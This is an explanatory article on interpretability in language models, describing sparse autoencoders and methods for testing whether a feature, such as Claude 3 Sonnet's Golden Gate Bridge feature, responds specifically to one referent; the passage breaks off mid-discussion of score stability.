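# Feature specificity in language models: how to tell whether a feature detects one particular thing

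## What a feature is, and what it means for one to be specific

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of it. In between, it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent. One of their units of analysis is the feature, a direction in the space of these numbers that they take to represent a single concept. Many features have broad subjects, such as monuments. Others appear to respond to one particular thing, and the best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in March 2024. The specificity of such a feature depends on whether it detects that one bridge rather than bridges in general, San Francisco, or places that tourists visit. Specificity covers several different properties,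 and distinguishing them requires some understanding of what a feature is and where it comes from.

### From tokens to directions

The models at issue are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the rest of the computation as traffic on a shared channel. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own result back, so at any depth the stream is simply the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Attention heads do some of the adding, by carrying information from one token's stream to another's. The rest comes from MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, which work on each token separately. In the standard design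 a block multiplies the stream vector $h$ by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The neurons are the hidden units between the two matrices, and a block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. An activation is any intermediate number, or list of numbers, that the network computes for a given input.

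Where in all this would a concept be? Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can recognise across contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction $\phi$ in activation space. If so, the dot product of $\phi$ with $h$ measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ should push the model's output towards the concept. On the strong version of the hypothesis the whole activation is a weighted sum of such directions:

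$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

The strengths $\alpha_i$ can depend on the text in arbitrarily complicated ways; only the last step, from strengths to vector, has to be linear. Researchers have found directions that behave like this for many concepts, but they have also found representations that do not fit the scheme, so Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

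Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, including an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car", which seems wrong. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any that a network has discovered and people have not. They preferred the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted it was slightly circular. In experimental work, a feature is usually whatever unit the researcher's tool returns, most often one unit of a sparse autoencoder.

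### Why researchers looked beyond single neurons

Neurons are the obvious place to look for concepts because the function $\sigma$ acts on each one separately, which gives the neurons' axes a special status. The residual stream's axes have no such status, since one could rotate it, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, so a network can use these to store more concepts than it has dimensions.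 The result is some interference, in which one active feature makes others look slightly active too, but this does little harm if each concept appears rarely. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in tiny networks with five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each feature registers at about 0.31 of its strength along its neighbours' directions. If language models store concepts this way, each neuron's axis partly aligns with many feature directions, and a researcher who inspects neurons one by one will mostly see mixtures.

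That argument persuaded much of the field, but the evidence for it is indirect. Polysemantic neurons can arise without any superposition, as Bricken and colleagues themselves showed with a small calculation. In it, a single on-off neuron helps predict which of four equally likely tokens, A to D, comes next. If the neuron fires for A alone, the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron. More recently, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that superposition was the wrong explanation even for the classic examples in vision models. It also estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one current language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models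 and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a greater number of them. The dispute is unresolved, but it matters less for the residual stream, where the coordinates have no special status and researchers need a way to find directions anyway.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network trained on the language model's activations. The SAE learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set called the dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which introduced the Golden Gate Bridge feature, applied this method to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The activation vector for one token, $\mathbf{x}$, has $D$ numbers, and the dictionary has $F$ features, where $F$ is much larger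 than $D$.

The encoder comes first. For each feature $i$ it computes

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

The dot product compares $\mathbf{x}$ with a pattern the autoencoder has learned for feature $i$. The bias $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ shifts the result, and a negative bias sets how closely $\mathbf{x}$ must match the pattern for the feature to activate. ReLU turns negative results into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. So $f_i$ is zero when the feature is off, and otherwise a positive number that gives the strength of its activation.

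The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i$$

Each feature has its own vector $\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i$, the direction it represents. The decoder multiplies each feature's vector by the feature's activation, then adds up the results and a fixed offset $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$.

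Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make the following loss small, on average, over a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i\|_2$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. With this term alone, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once for every token, and nothing would push any of them to mean anything. The second term, the L1 penalty, grows with the size of the activations, so activating a feature lowers the total loss only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty uses the size of the activations rather than the number of active features because that number doesn't change when the weights change slightly, so it would give gradient descent no signal.

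The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector because otherwise the autoencoder could halve every $f_i$ and double every $\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i$, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making anything sparser. Other designs prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder vector at one.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The training loss includes no term for concepts or for what the model goes on to write. Many of the resulting directions do make sense to a human reader, but training doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be checked for each feature.

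### Narrowness, specificity and sensitivity

When someone calls a feature specific, they may mean that its subject is narrow. Narrowness is a property of the feature's description, and depends on how many referents (particular people, places, objects or ideas) the description covers. "The Golden Gate Bridge" covers one. "San Francisco landmarks" also covers Alcatraz, and "monuments and popular tourist attractions", the label of another feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, also covers the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. "Transit infrastructure" describes a feature that fires on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. These categories don't all nest inside one another, since a subway tunnel is not a monument and the Sistine Chapel carries no traffic, but all four include the Golden Gate Bridge. If a feature fires on a sentence about the bridge, any of the four descriptions could fit,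 and we can only tell which does by testing the feature on other text.

Specificity, in the sense that Bricken and colleagues gave the word, concerns the match between the description and the activations: when the feature is on, the concept is usually present. Sensitivity is the converse: when the concept is present, the feature is usually on. As proportions,

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{feature active})$$

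$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{feature active} \mid \text{concept present})$$

Elsewhere in machine learning, the same two quantities are called precision and recall. (Medical statisticians use "specificity" differently, to mean the share of healthy people who test negative.) Neither precision nor recall implies that a feature's subject is narrow. A transit feature could be perfectly specific to transit infrastructure and still cover a broad subject.

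Researchers have paid much less attention to sensitivity, because they usually study a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that these texts cannot show when a feature fails to fire. They had a language model write new texts similar to each feature's examples and counted how often the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features that scored high for interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts.

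An invented example shows how one measure can rise as the other falls. Suppose that 100 tokens in a million-token text refer to the Golden Gate Bridge, and that a feature is active on 400 tokens, 90 of them about the bridge. Its activation exceeds half its maximum on only 72 tokens, 70 of them about the bridge.

| What counts as active (invented figures) | Active tokens | About the bridge | Specificity | Sensitivity |
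|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any activation above zero | 400 | 90 | 22.5% | 90% |
| Above half the maximum | 72 | 70 | 97% | 70% |

The same feature is imprecise in the first row and very precise in the second because the threshold is higher. Raising it removes 308 of the 310 false alarms but misses 20 more references to the bridge. Of the 328 weaker activations it excludes, only 6% concern the bridge. A figure for specificity is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold, the sensitivity at that threshold, and the rarity of the concept. If one token in ten thousand is about the bridge, even the first row's 22.5% is 2,250 times what a feature firing at random would achieve. Specificity in the medical sense doesn't help here, because it is above 99.9% in both rows as a result of nearly all text being about something else.

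Changing the description also changes the numbers. Suppose 250 of the 310 false alarms concern other San Francisco landmarks, and the text contains 2,000 tokens about San Francisco landmarks, including the bridge. Described as a landmark feature, and counting any activation, the same unit has a specificity of 85% and a sensitivity of 17%. A researcher can nearly always raise specificity by making the label vaguer, but the result is low sensitivity.

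Real features behave in much the same way. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active. They gave more weight to the strong activations because larger activations have larger effects on a model's predictions. They could argue this almost directly from the architecture of their one-layer model, but for deeper models the argument is heuristic. In a sample of text, the feature also failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic-script feature was active in exactly those places.

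For each feature that they examined closely, Bricken and colleagues set out to establish a list of claims, among them specificity, sensitivity and an appropriate effect on the output. Much the same demands apply to anyone who says that a feature detects X, the Golden Gate Bridge included. They have four questions to answer:

1. What does the feature fire on, at weak activations as well as strong ones?
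2. What does it miss? The texts that activate it cannot settle this, so the researcher has to start from the concept and go looking for silence.
3. Is the unit the model's own? A neuron is part of the model as trained, while an SAE feature is an approximation that a second network has learned, and its boundaries may owe something to that network's size and training.
4. What does the feature cause? An autoencoder that sees only activations could pick up a pattern in the text that the model never uses, so the researcher has to change the feature's value while the model runs and see whether the output changes to match.

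## Finding a feature for one referent: the Golden Gate Bridge case

To test whether a feature detects the Golden Gate Bridge, researchers first have to find it among millions of unlabeled features. Templeton and colleagues had to do this with Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. They chose the residual stream at the model's middle layer partly because the stream is smaller than the MLP layer and so takes less compute to work with, and partly because they expected the middle of the network to contain interesting, abstract features. An identifier such as 34M/31164353 gives the dictionary first (1M, 4M or 34M) and then the feature's number within it.

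Roughly 65% of the largest dictionary's features never fired over a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million in use. The share that never fired was 35% in the 4M dictionary and 2% in the 1M. The dictionaries also left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so the model may represent a concept even if a search finds no feature for it.

### From a phrase to a candidate

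To search for a named thing, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and noted which features were active on the final token. Attention in these models carries information only forwards, so the whole phrase is first available at that token. They had Claude 3 Sonnet describe what each of the five most strongly active features fires on. A person then judged from these descriptions whether the concept, or some part of it, was the most important thing about any of the five features.

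That judgement could depend on a single word. A feature described as "mentions of mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not count as a Feynman feature, but one described with "especially" instead of "such as" just barely counted. The person was judging a description written by a model, so a feature that passed this stage was only a candidate.

These were the five most active features on the word "Bridge" in the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge". The last column gives an example of other text that would fit each description.

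| Rank | Feature | What it responds to | What else would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34M/31164353 | The Golden Gate Bridge | Nothing else |
| 2 | 34M/17589304 | The word "bridge" in several languages | A footbridge over a stream |
| 3 | 34M/26596740 | Words in phrases involving "Golden Gate" | Golden Gate Park |
| 4 | 34M/21213725 | The word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges | The Brooklyn Bridge |
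| 5 | 34M/27724527 | Names of landmarks | Machu Picchu |

Only the top feature, 34M/31164353, has a description limited to this bridge. All five features fire on the same phrase, so that phrase alone can't show that the description is right, but other phrases could distinguish the features. Going by the descriptions, "the Brooklyn Bridge" should activate the features for the word "bridge", for named bridges and for landmarks, and "Golden Gate Park" should activate the one for "Golden Gate" phrases. Neither should strongly activate 34M/31164353.

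Templeton and colleagues often searched with contrasting prompts of this kind. They kept the features that were active on every prompt about a concept and discarded those that were also active on a second set of prompts without it. This was especially important for images, because some features fire on almost any picture. After they removed the features that were active on an image of Taylor Swift, the top feature for an image of the bridge was again 34M/31164353. The next three were two features for places, things and phone numbers in San Francisco, and one for descriptions of landmarks and nature trails. This contrast removed the features that respond to pictures in general but left those for the city. A contrast rules out only the alternatives it includes, so removing the city features would require pictures of Alcatraz or the city's cable cars in the second set.

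A variant described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of open dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models, ranks features instead of filtering them. It subtracts each feature's average activation on the contrasting examples from its average on the positive ones:

$$\Delta_i = \text{mean}_{\text{positive}}(f_i) - \text{mean}_{\text{negative}}(f_i)$$

Unlike the filter, the ranking doesn't eliminate a feature for one stray activation. But strong activation raises a feature's rank, so a feature for landmarks in general that fires strongly on the bridge can outrank a feature for the bridge itself that fires more weakly, unless the contrasting set contains other landmarks.

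Searching by label is quicker than either. Once a model has written a description of every feature, a researcher can type in "Golden Gate Bridge" and read the matches, without guessing which phrase will activate the right feature. But many features can share a label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, re-examined 722 features that experts had annotated by hand in two small open models, and found only 235 different annotations. The annotation "plural nouns" covered 101 features, and 82.1% of all the features shared their annotation with at least one other. The most common annotations in that collection all concern grammar, and the features come from many different layers, so shared labels are probably less common for place names within one dictionary. Still, most text containing "Golden Gate" is about the bridge, so a labelling model could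 easily give the feature for "Golden Gate" phrases the same label as the feature for the bridge itself.

McCann proposes, but does not test, another contrast as a remedy. Given two features that fire on much the same text, a judge would use the label to try to tell apart passages that activate one feature but not the other. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5, no better than guessing. Contrasting prompts are therefore better evidence than a matching label that a feature is about one referent, and the prompts closest to the referent are the most useful.

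Phrases and contrasts both favour features that fire strongly, so they work better for concepts that the text names than for concepts that the model has to infer. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, was among the five whose removal most affected the answer, but it ranked only 70th by activation strength across the sentence.

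### The bridge feature and its surroundings

Feature 34M/31164353 later became famous through Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a 24-hour public demonstration of the model with the feature amplified. The five strongest examples that Templeton and colleagues printed for it all contain the words "Golden Gate Bridge". They include a remark about the huge park next to the bridge, a plan to see it before sunset, and a passage on another structure that people compare with it. These examples alone can't rule out that the feature detects only that three-word string. Evidence against this is that the feature also responds to sentences about the bridge in languages such as Chinese, Russian and Greek, and to a picture of it, particularly as the dictionary's training data contained only text.

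The broader features also fire on things other than the bridge. Examples for the monuments and popular tourist attractions feature (1M/887839) include the Alamo, the Louvre, the pyramids and a visitor's complaint about the price of bathing in the Blue Lagoon. The transit infrastructure feature (1M/3) fires on a train line that has to cross one particular bridge, an aqueduct near Wrexham, and the Transbay Tube, a rail tunnel under San Francisco Bay. Both features come from the smallest dictionary, while the bridge feature comes from the largest. A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily replace broad features with narrow ones, however. The table above shows features for landmarks, for named bridges and for this one bridge in the same dictionary, all active on the same word. A mention of the bridge can therefore activate features at several levels of specificity, so finding a narrow feature doesn't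 imply that the model identifies the bridge through that feature alone.

Many individual things besides the bridge have their own features. Templeton and colleagues found features for Rosalind Franklin, Amelia Earhart, Abraham Lincoln and Albert Einstein in the 4M dictionary, and for Rwanda, Iceland, Belgium and Canada in the 34M one. Many of the country features fire on descriptions of a country as well as on its name. The strongest examples for Rwanda include text about coltan exports and the country's ruler, Paul Kagame. One of the strongest for Belgium is a list of waffles, chocolates and french fries. The Earhart examples include a passage about a woman who disappeared in 1937 while trying to fly around the world.

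The researchers picked these features by hand to illustrate the range they found, and did not report a graded check of specificity like the one for the bridge feature. The Franklin feature shows why such a check would be needed. Its strongest examples mention her X-ray image, her work on crystallography, and the accusation that Watson and Crick stole her research. Most writing about Franklin concerns the discovery of DNA's structure, so a feature for that discovery could have nearly the same top examples. Telling the two apart would require text about Watson and Crick that leaves Franklin out, and text about Franklin's other work, such as her research on viruses.

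Templeton and colleagues also looked at which features lie near the bridge feature. They measured closeness by the cosine similarity of the features' decoder vectors:

$$\cos(i,j) = \frac{\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_j}{\|\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_j\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Features for Alcatraz and for the Presidio, the park at the bridge's southern end, were close to the bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County were further away, and those for tourist destinations abroad, such as the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, were further still. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic listed other neighbours, including the Golden State Warriors basketball team, California's governor Gavin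 Newsom, the 1906 earthquake and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*.

People write about the basketball team, the film and the Golden Gate Bridge in connection with San Francisco, though none of the bridge's neighbours here is itself a bridge. Distance in this space therefore seems to reflect association at least as much as similarity. Nobody specified which features belong together when training the autoencoder, so the arrangement is some evidence that the directions reflect how the model organises its subject matter.

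The bridge feature's nearest neighbours are weak evidence that it is narrow, since a feature for San Francisco as a whole would presumably have many of the same ones. Two features can also have similar directions and still fire on different passages, because activation depends on the encoder, which has its own weights. The neighbours depend on the dictionary as well, because one San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary corresponds to eleven finer ones in the 34M dictionary. Neighbours are useful for choosing contrasts. If Alcatraz is among the bridge feature's nearest neighbours, text about Alcatraz is a good place to look for false alarms.

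### A sharp boundary without a proper name

It is easy to say what a feature covers when its subject has a name, but some features with unnamed subjects also have quite precise boundaries. The researchers noticed feature 1M/1013764 when it fired almost continuously on a bug in a short Python function, a variable misspelled as "rihgt". Several descriptions fitted this behavior, and the researchers eliminated them one by one.

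The feature also fired on the same bug in C and Scheme, two quite different languages, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire when the researchers put the same misspelling into ordinary English ("turn rihgt"), which suggests that it did not detect spelling mistakes in general. It also detected more than typos in code, since it fired on a division by zero and on a call to repeat a message minus one times, neither of which contains a typo. In the dictionary's dataset, the researchers found it active on array overflows, attempts to add a string to an integer, and assertions of obvious falsehoods such as 1==2. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, but suspected that many other features represent particular kinds of error.

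Code errors are a kind of thing and not a single referent, so this feature is broader than the bridge feature. It is still much narrower than a feature for code or mistakes in general, and no list of words would pick out the same cases. It was also the only concrete example the researchers had found of a code feature that spans many languages. Other code features carried over from Python to related languages such as Java but not to more distant ones such as Haskell.

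Feature 1M/697189, which responds to functions that add numbers, is similarly specific. It fires on the function name "bar" when the code defines bar as adding two numbers, but not when the code defines it as multiplying them. If bar calls another function, the feature fires only if that other function adds. The name is the same in every case, so it can't be what activates the feature.

### Repeating the search on open models

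Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so people outside Anthropic can only repeat the search on another model. The easiest place to start is Neuronpedia, an open-source platform where visitors can search more than 50 million features and other directions, either by the meaning of their labels or by running their own text through a model to see which ones activate. It hosts dictionaries for models including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 and Llama 3.3 70B.

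The most extensive set it lists for a single family is probably Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025 for its Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries for every layer of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The dictionaries have between about 16,000 and a million features, though the largest cover only the residual stream at four depths in each model. For most purposes, Google recommends dictionaries with 64,000 or 256,000 features, with 30 to 60 active at a time. The Qwen dictionaries have at most 128,000 features. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has a million, and the bridge feature came from one 32 times as large. A reader who looks for a particular landmark in the Gemma or Qwen dictionaries may therefore find only a feature for landmarks in general.

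However, narrow features do appear in much less advanced models. For GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, Neuronpedia lists a feature with two automatic labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo described it as "references to famous landmarks, particularly the 'Eiffel Tower'", and GPT-4o mini as "mentions of the Eiffel Tower". By the rule that Templeton and colleagues used for Feynman, the same feature would barely qualify as an Eiffel Tower feature with GPT-3.5 Turbo's label, but would easily qualify with GPT-4o mini's.

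Labels of this kind are usually based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly, which can be unrepresentative of everything it fires on. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated the main steps of the Claude study on Llama 3.1 8B, using open dictionaries of about 32,000 features per layer. At layer 18 of 32, they found a feature whose label, "mentions of coffee and related terms", was mostly accurate. It fired on "coffee", "espresso" and text about coffee in German and Japanese, but missed some technical terms such as "portafilter" and "ristretto". At layer 29, a feature labelled "references to coffee" fired on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". A "Morocco" feature likewise fired on "mor", and a feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences also fired on exposure in photography.

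The likely explanation is that far more text mentions coffee than coffins, so the handful of top examples given to the labelling model may not include any coffins. The label then fits all of those examples but is still wrong about the feature. A contrasting prompt easily exposes the error, if someone thinks of one. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and didn't estimate how common such errors are.

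Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma 3 27B more systematically. Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content instead of wording or language. These features failed to fire on the same sentence in Serbian up to four times as often as on a reworded English version. Converting Serbian text between its Latin and Cyrillic alphabets changes the letters but not the words, yet the features missed up to 1.35 times as many sentences in Cyrillic as in Latin. The fourfold figure is an upper bound because Karne chose features that fired on English and Russian, but the comparison between alphabets doesn't have that bias. Nothing in the labels indicated that they were less reliable in some languages or alphabets than in others.

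## Checking that the feature fires only on its referent

A label written from a feature's strongest activations can miss other things that activate it. For example, a feature that fires strongly on "coffee" may also fire weakly on "coffin". A test of specificity therefore has to cover the feature's full range of activations, including the weakest. For each activation, a person or an automated method must judge whether the concept is present, which is much easier for some concepts than for others, such as a bridge.

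### Concepts that a program can recognise

In their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues chose concepts that a short program could recognise. For each concept they estimated how much likelier a string $s$ would be in that kind of text than in the dataset as a whole:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)}$$

A positive score means that the string is more typical of the context than of text in general. They modelled DNA, for example, as random strings of the letters A, T, C and G, so any particular six-letter string has a probability of $1/4^6$, or 1 in 4,096. If the same string had a probability of one in ten million in general text, the ratio would be about 2,400. A single token such as "CAT" could easily come from either source, so they always scored at least two tokens together. For Arabic and Hebrew, they used each script's Unicode blocks.

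A score for every token makes it possible to calculate the share of Arabic script at each level of activation. Correlating the score with the feature's activation combines specificity and sensitivity in one number. The correlation was 0.74 for Arabic script, 0.8 for DNA, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64, a way of writing binary data as text.

Even when a concept has an exact alphabet, a low correlation between the feature and the program used to identify the concept can come from errors in the program. Bricken and colleagues inspected examples where the DNA feature and the program disagreed, and in all but two the feature did indicate DNA. The program had rejected strings such as "TGG AGT" because of the space. The base64 program was too broad, since it accepted hexadecimal strings, for which the dictionary had a separate feature.

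A text's alphabet doesn't show whether it is about the Golden Gate Bridge, and Templeton and colleagues dropped the likelihood test for Claude 3 Sonnet because it does not extend to more abstract features. A program that searches for the words "Golden Gate Bridge" would count the feature's responses to Chinese and Russian sentences about the bridge as false alarms, along with its responses to English passages that just call it "the bridge". It would also give a perfect score to a feature that detected only the three-word string.

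### Grading the bridge feature's activations

Templeton and colleagues instead used a language model as the judge. For each of four features (the bridge, brain sciences, monuments, and transit infrastructure), they took roughly 1,000 activations from the dictionary's training text and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family, grade each one from 0 to 3. The examples in the last column are invented.

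| Grade | Relation between the description and the text | What might earn it for the bridge feature |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The description cleanly identifies the activating text | "We cycled over the Golden Gate Bridge" |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the activating text, or related to the context nearby | A ferry trip to Alcatraz |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related, or related to a more distant part of the context | A hotel review that mentioned the bridge several sentences earlier |
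| 0 | It is irrelevant throughout | A soup recipe |

For all four features, Opus judged the texts behind strong activations to be highly consistent with the feature's description. The researchers also checked a number of these grades by hand. The bridge feature's strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. Its weaker activations also occurred on text about related tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments.

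The grades are good evidence about the strong activations, but the researchers picked these four features because they had straightforward descriptions, so the results are weak evidence about the typical feature. In a random sample, features were more specific than neurons from the preceding layer. Vague labels also tend to score higher on the rubric, as they do on any measure of specificity, so the same feature might have received even higher grades if it had been labelled "famous landmarks".

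Templeton and colleagues offered several explanations for why the feature's weak activations are less specific to the bridge. Activation strength might represent the model's confidence that the bridge is present. The feature might respond strongly to central examples of its concept and weakly to related ideas, such as other San Francisco landmarks. The autoencoder might have failed to separate neighbouring features cleanly, or the description of the feature might be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations.

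A feature may also fire on something other than its referent because of interference between directions that are not quite perpendicular. Suppose the pattern the encoder has learned for the Golden Gate Bridge overlaps by 0.2 with the model's direction for Alcatraz, and the feature's bias is −1. A passage that activates the Alcatraz direction at strength 10 adds 2 to the bridge feature's sum, so the feature fires at strength 1. It fires at strength 9 on a passage that activates the bridge direction at strength 10.

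If weak activation represents low confidence, it should be common on ambiguous text, such as a mention of "the bridge" in a San Francisco travel diary. If it comes from interference, it should also appear on text that is clearly about Alcatraz. The researchers did not test these explanations against one another, but they noted that weak activations often have some connection to the concept, sometimes a remote one. For example, the transit infrastructure feature fires weakly on assembly instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

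### How much the weak activations matter

Some readers drew a less favourable conclusion from the same grades. The feature's weak activations greatly outnumber its strong ones, so text at the median activation is irrelevant to the Golden Gate Bridge by the study's own rubric. These readers think the researchers named the feature after its strongest activations, and that the name is wrong for most of the text on which the feature fires.

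Templeton and colleagues had already given part of a reply. They did not expect very weak activations to mean much, and they argued that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. If so, counting every activation equally is misleading. One alternative is to weight each activation by its size:

$$\text{weighted specificity} = \frac{\sum_{t\,:\,\text{concept present}} f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)}{\sum_t f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)}$$

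Here $t$ runs over all the tokens in the text. Bricken and colleagues plotted the Arabic feature's activations this way and found that most of the total activation magnitude came from Arabic script.

The weighting can make a large difference. In the invented example from the first section, the feature was active on 400 tokens, of which 90 concerned the bridge. Suppose the 72 strong activations average 0.8 of the maximum and the 328 weak ones average 0.05, whether or not the tokens concern the bridge. The total activation is then 74, with 57 on tokens about the bridge. The weighted specificity is 77%, compared with 22.5% when every activation counts equally, but the median activation is still almost certainly a false alarm.

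Another response is to discard the weak activations. Templeton and colleagues observed that setting activations below a threshold to zero can make a feature more specific at the low end of its activation range without substantially increasing the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

These replies justify calling the unit a Golden Gate Bridge feature when it is strongly active, but they don't fully answer the objection. The claim needs a threshold for "strongly active", and the researchers plotted the grades against activation strength without choosing one. Without it, anyone who lists the features active on a passage and reads their labels will often see "Golden Gate Bridge" beside unrelated text.

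A small reconstruction error also doesn't prove that weak activations don't affect the model. Later layers could combine many of them, and we can't explain their combined effect without explaining the weak activations themselves. If the feature's weak response to Alcatraz is part of how the model represents San Francisco landmarks, a threshold that removes this response produces a cleaner detector but leaves out part of what the direction represents.

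### Predicting activations from a description

The rubric starts with activations and checks whether the description fits them. Another approach starts with the description, which a language model uses to predict where the feature will fire. OpenAI researchers devised the earliest version, called simulation, for neurons in 2023. The model predicts an activation strength for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

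The result depends heavily on the choice of text. A common design mixes a feature's strongest examples with random passages. A sparse feature is nearly always inactive on random passages, so this design mainly tests whether the model can distinguish large activations from zero. Bricken and colleagues used 60 short examples per feature and took half of them from across the feature's whole range of activation, because many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning if one looks only at their top examples.

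Simulation also takes a lot of compute. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced tests that need less. In detection, the scoring model reads whole passages and judges which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, it reads passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Across 81 descriptions, the rank correlation between scores and human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

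They also found a trade-off that resembles the dispute over the bridge feature. Descriptions based only on top examples were better at ruling out passages that didn't activate the feature, but they missed many of the weaker activations. Descriptions based on the whole range of activations predicted more of the weak ones but could be too broad to be useful. "The Golden Gate Bridge" is a description of the first kind. "Landmarks and bridges, especially in San Francisco" might cover more of the feature's activations, but it would no longer pick out one referent.

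A coherent feature can score poorly because its description is bad. For this reason, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the tests so that they need no description. This makes dictionaries easier to compare, but checking that a feature fires only on its referent still requires a description. Without one, a test might show that a feature's activations have something in common, but not that they have the Golden Gate Bridge in common.

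Scores for individual features have also turned out to be unstable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features in each of two models while varying one part of the procedure at a time. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

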